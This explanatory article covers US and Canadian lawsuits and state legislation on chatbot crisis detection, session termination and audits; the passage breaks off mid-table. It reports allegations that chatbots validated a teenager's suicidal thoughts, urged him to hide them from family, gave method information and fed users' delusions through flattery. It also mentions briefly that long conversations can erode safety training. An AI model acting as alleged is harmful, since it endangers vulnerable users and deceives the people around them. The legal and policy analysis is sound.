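# Mandatory safety mechanisms for consumer AI chatbots: crisis detection, session termination and independent audits

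## The lawsuits and the safety measures they ask courts to order

A consumer AI chatbot is a program that converses with the public on almost any subject. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Google's Gemini and Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters or build their own. Hundreds of millions of people use these products for homework, advice and company, and some tell a chatbot that they want to die or to hurt someone. Since 2024, bereaved families and, more recently, survivors of a school shooting have sued the companies, alleging that the chatbots made a crisis worse and that the companies could have interrupted it.

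Most of these plaintiffs want compensation, but many also ask the court to order safety measures. These include crisis detection (software that recognises when a user may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or harming others), session termination (ending or blocking a conversation) and independent audits of whether the company has met its legal duties. Legislators have put many of the same measures into bills and laws. Those laws place the duties on the operator, meaning the person or company that makes a chatbot available to users.

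### Where a safety measure can act

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good and bad answers. The later training gives it a strong tendency to refuse dangerous questions, but unusual phrasing or a long build-up can sometimes get it to answer them.

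Companies also write rules for how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers use these rules in training and add further instructions, which users don't see, before each conversation. Getting the model to follow a rule every time is much harder than editing the rule, which takes minutes.

Classifiers are separate models that run alongside the chatbot's model and assign text to a category such as "self-harm risk", usually by scoring it against a threshold. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC filed in October 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, describes OpenAI's classifiers as scoring every message and uploaded image for self-harm, violence and sexual content. The company decides whether a score leads to a hotline number, a refusal, a review by an employee, a locked account or no action.

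A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the application sends it the conversation so far each time. A memory feature adds notes saved from earlier chats. Those notes could help reveal a user's decline over several weeks, which a classifier that scores one message at a time will miss. They also make the chatbot seem to know the user, and the Raines allege that this deepened their son's dependence on it.

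Ordinary account software surrounds all of this and handles ages, time limits, links to a parent's account and bans. It is the most predictable part of the product because a programmer can write rules there that run the same way every time. A legal requirement to lock an account is therefore technically quite different from a requirement that a model never give a certain answer.

The Raines' lawyers quote a post of 26 August 2025 in which OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long exchange. They also cite OpenAI's published test results for GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used. It scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers sent single questions, and 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns.

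### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent case in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, its founders, and Google. As Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, she alleged that a manipulative, human-like chatbot drew the boy into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025, the judge let most of her claims proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the case was dismissed in October without being heard by a jury.

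Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and had come to confide in it. The Raines allege that over several months the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, encouraged him to hide them from his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI had loosened its written rules for how the chatbot should handle self-harm before Adam died. A legislative measure, Adam's Law, is named after him.

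The allegation that matters most for anyone drafting a safety rule is that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but the company never stopped a conversation. According to the Raines' lawyers, the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The systems scored 181 of the 377 messages above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent, and ChatGPT's memory held his age. The lawyers say OpenAI did have software that refused requests for song lyrics and other copyrighted text.

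These figures come from the plaintiffs' own analysis. Slightly more than half of the flagged messages (196) scored 50 percent or lower. Only 23 scored above 90 percent, so a company that acted only on those would have ignored the other 354. The lawyers add that an image Adam uploaded on the day he died, which they regard as the clearest warning, scored zero for self-harm risk. That score supports the claim that the product was defective, but it also means that a rule triggered by single scores would have missed the image. The case for intervention depends on the accumulation of flags over months.

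According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows the chatbot did not cause his death. The company also said he had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In a statement on its approach to mental health litigation, OpenAI added that the original complaint included selective portions of the chats that needed more context.

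The two sides' numbers are compatible, since a system can flag 377 messages and also recommend help 100 times. The parties disagree about whether recommending help is enough when the conversation then continues, and whether anything OpenAI could have done would have changed the outcome. The second point is hard for the family to prove, given the history OpenAI describes. But OpenAI's defence also raises a problem for legislators, because if its count is right, a law that only required a chatbot to display a crisis line would have changed very little in this case.

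### What the Raines ask the court to order

In their complaint, the Raines ask the court to order eight measures, lettered (a) to (i) with no (c). The table lists each measure, the part of the product it would change, and a point a judge would still have to settle.

| Measure demanded | Where it would act | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification for ChatGPT users | Account sign-up | The method, and what adults must hand over |
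| Parental consent and parental controls for all minors | Account settings | Which controls, and what happens to a teenager with no willing parent |
| Automatic ending of a conversation "when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed" | Classifiers and the application | Whether all talk of self-harm counts or only talk of methods, and how long the block lasts |
| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal ideation | Classifiers and linked accounts | How sure the system must be, and what to do when home is the danger |
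| Hard-coded refusals of questions about methods, which users cannot circumvent | Model training and filters on replies | Whether any system can meet that standard |
| Clear, prominent warnings about psychological dependency | The screen | When they appear and how often |
| No marketing to minors without appropriate safety disclosures | Advertising | What a disclosure must contain |
| Quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor | Company records and tests | Who chooses and pays the monitor, and what the monitor may see |

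The complaint is least precise about what should trigger the end of a conversation. In early coverage, the Los Angeles Times (2025) described a chatbot that would end conversations when users discussed methods of suicide or self-harm, while ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* described one that would end them when either subject came up at all. The broader version would cut off a student writing about suicide in a novel, or a grieving parent. Elsewhere, the complaint uses a third trigger, "self-harm content".

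In the same passage, the Raines make two demands that are not in the main list. They want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors where it lacked appropriate safeguards, and to keep auditable records of where its data comes from. Deletion would be by far the most expensive demand in the case. It would not directly help a user in crisis, since its purpose is to keep the company from benefiting from data it should not have used.

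### The suits that followed

Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California state courts on 6 November 2025. Four of the cases concerned deaths by suicide. In the other three, survivors said ChatGPT had fed their delusions or mental breakdowns.

Some demands are more specific than others. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, asked for automatic termination of conversations about suicide or self-harm, much as the Raines had. But they wanted reports to go to a user's emergency contacts, because an adult has no supervising parent to notify. Two of the survivors made general demands. Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin seeks to compel "reasonable safeguards for consumers across all AI products, especially, ChatGPT" in the opening pages of the *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that litigates against technology companies.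 The organisation used the same words for Allan Brooks of Ontario in his own *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025).

"All AI products" is much broader than the Raines' list, and "reasonable safeguards" is far less definite. The survivors' cases also show a gap in that list, because its conversation-ending and reporting measures are triggered when suicide or self-harm comes up. A man whose chatbot agrees for weeks that he has made a world-changing discovery may never mention either, so a system built to the Raines' specification could work as designed without ever responding to his situation.

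In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Florida man. He alleges that Gemini drew Jonathan into a delusion that the chatbot was his wife, and that it encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had identified itself as an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis line many times. OpenAI's defence in Raine was similar, and Google's raises the same doubt about how much a referral achieves.

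Plaintiffs continued to file suits through 2026. In June, Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, filed Tech Justice Law's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which asks for both damages and an injunction. In October, Tech Justice Law announced three more cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. An anonymous plaintiff who says ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions asks the court to stop OpenAI from providing any therapy through the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

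States are also plaintiffs. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with a denial, "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's page about parental controls.

### Tumbler Ridge

The largest group of cases concerns violence against other people. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and she opened a second account. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, as The Canadian Press reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

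Families of victims filed seven suits in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Thirty more plaintiffs, including school staff and students, sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia is also suing. Premier David Eby blamed the September filings on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

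The Tumbler Ridge cases rest on a different theory from Raine. The plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent because it knew enough to ban the account but did not report it. On the undisputed facts, crisis detection worked at least well enough for someone to act on it, and OpenAI imposed the most drastic form of session termination available. The ban failed because the user came back on a second account that nothing linked to the first. Legislators who read only the Raine complaint might miss this limit and conclude that ending conversations is the missing safeguard.

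OpenAI has not yet had to respond to the merits of the lawsuits. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there and the cases involve the province's policing, gun regulation and mental health care. If OpenAI wins, Canadian courts will decide what the Californian company owed to people in Canada.

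OpenAI lost a different argument on 3 December. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs on 8 December, apart from conversations about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. According to The Canadian Press, she found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. She also described ChatGPT's responses to someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as central to the cases. The release will let the public compare the allegations with the conversations, which is seldom possible this early in a lawsuit.

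In a parallel case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on that duty would matter beyond Florida, because most of the Tumbler Ridge claims depend on some version of it.

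### What a court can order, and whom it binds

An injunction, also called injunctive relief, is a court order to do or stop doing something, and it is separate from damages. A party that disobeys one risks being held in contempt of court, with fines that can grow until it complies. Judges can include an injunction in a final judgment, or issue a preliminary one while the case is pending if waiting would cause irreparable harm.

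In Raine, all eight safety measures depend on one of the family's seven claims, brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute that allows injunctions and the return of money but no damages. The other six claims, for product liability, negligence and death, seek money. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property, which explains why the complaint mentions that Adam paid for a monthly ChatGPT subscription. A judge, not a jury, decides claims under this statute, so the Raines could win a very large verdict and still get none of the measures in the table.

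An injunction must also be specific, because it is unfair to punish someone for breaking a vague order. Federal rules require the order to state its terms and describe in reasonable detail what the party must do, and state courts apply a similar principle. An order to "implement reasonable safeguards" would probably be too vague. A judge could far more easily enforce an order to "submit to quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor", once someone had defined what the monitor checks.

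The order binds the defendant, its officers, employees and agents, and others who knowingly help it to disobey, but not its competitors. If the Raines won everything they ask for, ChatGPT would have to end certain conversations, but Gemini and smaller chatbots would not have to change. Other trial courts would also remain free to rule differently. Binding them takes a published decision from an appeal court, which usually comes years later and would establish a legal principle rather than a list of features.

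Lawsuits usually settle before any of this can happen. The parties sign a private contract, the plaintiff drops the case, and the judge makes no finding about whether the product was defective. A settlement can include safety commitments, but unless the parties ask the judge to turn it into a court order (a consent decree), only they can enforce it, and the public may never learn what it contains. The incentives also favour settling for money. A company facing a strong case can pay to avoid both a damaging trial and a court order governing its product, and a bereaved parent may understandably accept.

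The lawsuits can still help change products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats that November, while the Garcia case was pending. Both changes match demands plaintiffs had made. But each company chose its own version, and could later withdraw it unless a court order or statute required it. No court appears to have ordered any of the measures the Raines requested by early December 2026.

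### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

The lawsuits against Character.AI added to its costs but did not by themselves bankrupt it, and the company was already spending far more than it earned. Its computing costs were $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

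Character Technologies' bankruptcy petition automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Plaintiffs become creditors, who file claims and wait for a share of whatever remains. Lawsuits against other defendants, such as Google, can ordinarily continue, as can government actions to enforce public safety and consumer protection laws. Kentucky's attorney general, who has alleged that Character.AI used children's personal disclosures to improve its model without valid parental consent, can therefore generally keep seeking an injunction against the company, while families cannot.

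The sale creates a further difficulty because the company's court notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), proposes to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". Under such an order, the buyer takes the product without the old claims, which are to be paid from the sale price. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware read this power broadly in a 2003 case about Trans World Airlines, letting the buyer take the airline free of workers' discrimination claims. Someone whom the chatbot harms after the sale could still sue the new owner. A family with an older claim would probably be left with the old company, and an injunction against it would accomplish nothing because it would no longer have a chatbot to make safer. A statute avoids this problem because its duties apply to whoever operates the product.

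According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the consumer platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, plus some of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million. Together the bids would bring in about $44.7 million in cash, roughly five months of losses at the August rate. Lawyers, lenders and suppliers will have claims on that money, as will any injured users.

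State attorneys general have tried to use the sale to obtain some of what private plaintiffs could not. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition told the court that any sale should address the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", including child safety and age checks. Jones counts 39 states and the District of Columbia in the group. On 20 November, the states also asked Judge Brendan Shannon to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and the models the company had trained on it.

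The Raines' demand for deletion rests on similar reasoning. Jones cites earlier Federal Trade Commission orders that made the owners of Kurbo, a weight-loss programme used by children, and of the photo app Everalbum destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data. It is much less certain that a bankruptcy judge will order a company to destroy its main asset while creditors are waiting for the proceeds. According to Faisal, the hearing on whether the sales go through is on 7 and 8 December.

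## The kinds of rule proposed in the United States

A statute can bind every operator in a state at once, which a victory for the Raines could not do. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, put the number of state chatbot safety bills at nearly 100 by August 2026.

The proposals differ most in who decides what a safe chatbot must do. If a law only requires a crisis protocol (a written procedure for what the chatbot and its operator do when they detect a crisis), the operator decides. If it prescribes features, such as an hourly reminder, the legislature decides. Some bills instead bar children from certain chatbots. Others require the operator to assess its own risks and pay an outsider to check the assessment. A duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without a fixed list of measures, leaves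 the decision to a court, usually after someone has been harmed. Statutes often mix these approaches, so classifying one means identifying its main obligation.

### Keeping and publishing a crisis protocol

New York passed S-3008C in 2025. The law requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service, and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California followed with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first such law with protections specific to young people.

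Under SB 243, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the details on its website. From July 2027, the operator must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. California's definition of "companion chatbot" can include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

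Companies can accept this kind of law because it costs little to follow and lets each operator fit the procedure to its product. Tom Pickett, who runs the mental health app Headspace, called SB 243 a "reasonable balance" in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) and hoped it would raise standards at companies without good protocols. Publishing the procedure is also somewhat useful in itself, because a regulator or a plaintiff can compare what a company promised with what its chatbot did.

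But neither state sets a minimum for how many crises the protocol must catch, and a chatbot can show the referral and then continue the conversation. OpenAI's defence in Raine shows how little a referral alone might change. An analysis for legislators, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), gave emotional manipulation as the problem the bill was meant to address, and a hotline number does little about that.

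Advocates also had narrower complaints. SB 243's extra protections for minors applied only when the operator knew a user was a minor, and Axios reported the criticism that companies could easily claim not to know. According to the trade group TechNet, whose comments appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), SB 243 originally required third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement after companies objected to the burden and to disclosing proprietary information.

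### Prescribing particular features

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027, require crisis protocols and also regulate the chatbot's design. Washington requires operators to remind minors every hour that the chatbot is not human, and bars manipulative techniques for keeping them engaged. Oregon prohibits operators from using rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, to hold a minor's attention.

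The great advantage of a prescribed feature is that people can check it. Anyone with a phone and a spare hour can find out whether the reminder appears, whereas judging a crisis protocol takes expertise and access to the company's records. The operator also knows exactly what it has to build. (A ban on "manipulative" techniques gives up some of this clarity, since someone must still decide which replies count.)

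Legislators have to guess correctly, though, and for every product at once. TechNet raised this problem with California's 2026 bill, which capped the time minors could spend with a chatbot. TechNet pointed out that because the state's definition covers general assistants, the cap would apply to both a product built for companionship and a 17-year-old's homework helper. A feature that is easy to verify may also make little difference to a teenager in crisis. California's AB 1988 proposed something closer to the Raines' main demand, a suspension of the chatbot's replies after signs of crisis. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) records that the bill stalled in June 2026 when its author cancelled the final committee hearing.

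Precise rules also make it worthwhile to lobby over their exact wording. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for the broadcaster NPR that technology companies were trying to get state rules written to exempt some of their key products. An exemption of a few words can matter more than all the safety features a rule requires, because exempt products don't have to include them.

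### Barring minors from certain chatbots

California came close to a much stricter law in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, passed the Assembly 59 to 12 that June, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025). It would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Adam Raine's parents were among those who urged Newsom to sign it.

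Newsom vetoed AB 1064 when he signed SB 243. He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but warned that the bill could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He promised to work with legislators on a new bill the following year. Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, blamed the technology lobby in a statement carried in Contra Costa News' *governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025).

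Newsom's reading of the text was reasonable, though lobbying may well have influenced the veto. Since training cannot rule out harmful replies, almost any general chatbot is "foreseeably capable" of producing one. A cautious lawyer would have told an operator to exclude everyone under 18. Supporters could reply that product safety ought to work this way, and that a company unable to make a chatbot safe for children shouldn't offer it to them. Their underlying disagreement with Newsom was over how much children would lose without access to chatbots.

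The evidence on that point is thin and comes mostly from interested parties. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Losing those uses would be a real drawback of a ban on general assistants. The figure is a much weaker argument for access to a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, and it doesn't rule out that the same teenagers also confide in ChatGPT.

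The federal GUARD Act tries to limit that burden by targeting AI companions specifically. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. Their original text would ban companions for minors, require operators to verify every user's age, and create criminal penalties for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The age checks would also burden adults, because an operator cannot exclude children without checking everyone.

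Bans also work only on companies that obey them, so teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raises this risk about voluntary safety commitments, and it applies at least as strongly to bans. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes blanket bans and age verification as failed ideas carried over from social media. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model text for legislators who want strong rules, states that it does not outlaw chatbots. Still, Newsom's veto did not end the approach. By July 2026 New York had passed a bill, S 9051, that built on AB 1064's language, and several California groups wanted their state to copy it.

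### Risk assessment and audit: the making of Adam's Law

A ballot measure almost took the place of the promised new bill. After the veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each proposed a California ballot initiative, then merged the two in early 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy and audits. Initiatives appeal to companies that expect regulation anyway, because the legislature generally cannot amend a measure that voters have passed unless the measure allows it.

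Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to the text and to OpenAI's part in writing it. In March they published an open letter headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the initiative had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. Business groups also preferred the ordinary legislative process, where they had a say. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, but legislators based two parallel bills on the initiative's framework.

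Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 1119 in February. The Senate passed it 39–0 on 19 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). A week later the Assembly voted 66–8 to pass AB 2023, by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. The three legislators eventually put their names to SB 1119, and Padilla moved AB 2023 to the inactive file on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026).

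SB 1119 centers on a risk assessment. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must evaluate whether it could cause a child any of four "covered harms": foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, a highly offensive intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination. The operator must record its methods and results, including a justification if it relied solely on public benchmarks, and then take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found. If it lets children use the chatbot, it must publish a child safety policy, and an independent auditor later examines whether it has followed the law.

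This arrangement lets safeguards vary by product, so a homework assistant and a role-play app don't need the same ones. It also means legislators don't have to predict every harm. However, they attached a long list of prescribed features to the same bill, including default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day. TechNet argued that fixed time limits take the place of the operator's own assessment, which is supposed to determine the right safeguards.

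The California Chamber of Commerce led the business opposition. In an April 2026 letter, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), its coalition accepted in principle that young people should have access with extra protection, but objected to most of the proposed mechanisms. It wrote that children differ so much in age and resilience that no operator could reliably judge what would cause "severe" emotional harm to a "reasonable child". It said that the duty to mitigate any identified risk in effect required operators to foresee all future harms, and that publishing frank assessments would give plaintiffs material for lawsuits. It also considered audits expensive and poorly suited to measuring a product's effect on minors.

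Some of this was overstated, since the bill required reasonable mitigation, not perfect foresight. The worry about candour is harder to dismiss, because a company that knows a plaintiff's lawyer will read its risk assessment has a reason to write a bland one. CalChamber also asked legislators to wait and learn from SB 243, which it wrongly said would take effect in July 2027. Only that law's annual reporting starts then, and its crisis duties had already applied for more than three months.

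TechNet's best argument was that SB 1119 overlapped with SB 243. SB 243 required break reminders for minors every three hours, while SB 1119 called for notices to be repeated "periodically", and each bill had its own crisis protocol and test for sexual content. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said annual assessments and audits would burden small companies most. It also thought a proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies (those that flatter or agree with users to keep them engaged) was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment.

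Child-safety groups wanted stricter rules. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective would support the bill only if it included parts of New York's S 9051. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on training models on children's conversations. Oakland Privacy wanted the rules to protect adults as well, though it also suggested auditing every two years instead of annually.

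The version before the Assembly committee on 1 July had been amended on 25 June. Legislators amended it again on 17 and 28 August. The table compares the June text with the enacted one, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | Bill as amended in June | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Telling parents | Within 12 hours, if a linked account shows a substantial risk of any covered harm | On a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, either notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line |
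| Memory | Conversations deleted within 48 hours unless a parent consents to memory | No use of past chats in new ones by default, with exceptions for safety and for users aged 16 and over |
| Push notifications | Off during set hours | Off by default at all hours |
| Flattery and intimacy | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against disproportionate flattery, romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance |
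| Audits | Every year, under rules from the Attorney General | First due by 2029, then every two years, with smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | No longer listed |

Companies won most of the changes to procedure and liability. The statute also uses a phrase CalChamber recommended in April, which ties the privacy harm to rights "protected by state or federal law". Legislators addressed TechNet's complaint about overlap by deleting SB 243's separate rules for minors, but they kept the "reasonable child" wording.

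The bill became stricter about the chatbot's behaviour. It gained provisions against simulated romance and against claims of a special relationship with the child, which partly satisfies the teachers' union, but it does not ban simulated friendship. Child-safety groups lost most on the duty to tell parents. If the operator detects an imminent threat of suicide, it can choose to offer the crisis line instead of warning a parent who has linked accounts. It does not have to try to reach a parent until it knows the child has died or seriously self-harmed as a result of the conversations.

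The law restricts chatbots' memory by default, but the restriction does not cover information needed to keep a child safe. This is a compromise, because memory may help chatbots detect warning signs but allegedly also fosters dependence. OpenAI stressed the first point in a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), which called memory integral to recognising "concerning patterns".

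That letter, dated 28 August, strongly endorsed the bill. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days earlier with default protections, parental controls and notifications in high-risk situations, so it had already built much of what the law would require. That makes the law easier for OpenAI to endorse than for competitors that haven't started. OpenAI also wrote that continued study would offer chances to "improve key provisions", which suggests it has not finished negotiating.

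The same week, Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill, according to Politico reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. Politico also reported that the amendments of 28 August narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. Nothing public shows that Altman obtained this change, although the timing invites suspicion. Trade groups had been attacking the liability provisions for months.

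The Assembly passed the final bill 64–4 on 31 August, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 39–0. The Raines called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that Newsom signed it on 10 September as one of 13 bills on children's online safety.

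Adam's Law contains weaker versions of several measures the family seeks in court. The complaint demands age verification, while the law requires operators to use an age signal or treat every user as a child. The law requires audits every two years rather than every quarter. The family also wants chatbots to end conversations about self-harm automatically, which the law does not require. Its one-hour limit applies whatever the subject, so a ten-minute conversation about suicide would not trigger it.

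Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027, but the section deleting SB 243's rules for minors has no delayed date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as California statutes normally do. For the six months between, the state would have neither the old break reminders and sexual-content rules for minors nor the new ones, unless another law covers them. SB 243's crisis protocol continues to apply to users of all ages throughout.

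### A general duty of care

The newest proposal would rely far less on lists. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) called on Congress to impose a duty of care on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. These companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors, test their products for those harms and report the results publicly. If a child was still harmed, a court would decide whether the company had acted reasonably.

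The group mainly argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary safeguards. It cites a finding that large AI companies had followed only about half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also points to leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, to bring them back. On this view, a company that profits from longer conversations shouldn't be the only judge of when they become dangerous.

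Unlike a list of features, a duty of care can also cover harms nobody thought to list, such as the delusions described in the survivors' lawsuits. Those plaintiffs are adults, however, and the proposal covers only minors, as does nearly all of Adam's Law. An adult in the same position would have to rely on a crisis protocol law or on ordinary negligence law.

Negligence law already requires reasonable care in many situations, but a company can deny at the start of a lawsuit that it had a relevant duty at all, as OpenAI does in the Florida State University case. A statutory duty toward minors would settle at least part of that dispute in advance for the cases it covered. The parties would still dispute whether the company breached the duty and whether the breach caused the harm. Required testing would also give a family evidence that it otherwise has to obtain from the company in court.

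Americans for Responsible Innovation uses ChatGPT for Teens as a test case. In October, Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after finding that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation believes that OpenAI would probably have caught the problem before release if risk assessments and a duty of care had been mandatory. That may be true, but a company can misjudge a test result or release the product anyway. The rating is better evidence against trusting a company's description of its safeguards. It is also awkward for OpenAI, whose August letter had presented the same product as proof of its commitment.

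The usual objection to the duty is that it is vague. CalChamber's complaint about the "reasonable child" would be stronger against a law written mostly in such language. Companies unsure what a jury will consider reasonable may bar their chatbots from discussing suicide at all with young users, including those who need to talk, or they may shut minors out, which would produce the ban that Newsom wanted to avoid. A sensible version would combine the duty with a few minimum requirements, so that companies know the least they must do and courts can still handle cases nobody foresaw.

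California has moved partly in this direction for online services in general. AB 2246, which Newsom also signed in 2026, requires businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to children, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). AB 2246 replaces an earlier children's design law and drops that law's mandatory impact assessments, which a federal appeals court had found unconstitutional. The risk assessments in Adam's Law may face a similar challenge.

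### Which rules are law

At least five statutes in four states impose crisis-related duties on operators of companion chatbots. The table sorts them by main obligation. Other states regulate chatbots more narrowly. Utah, for example, has had a law on mental health chatbots since 2025.

| Main obligation | Statute | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
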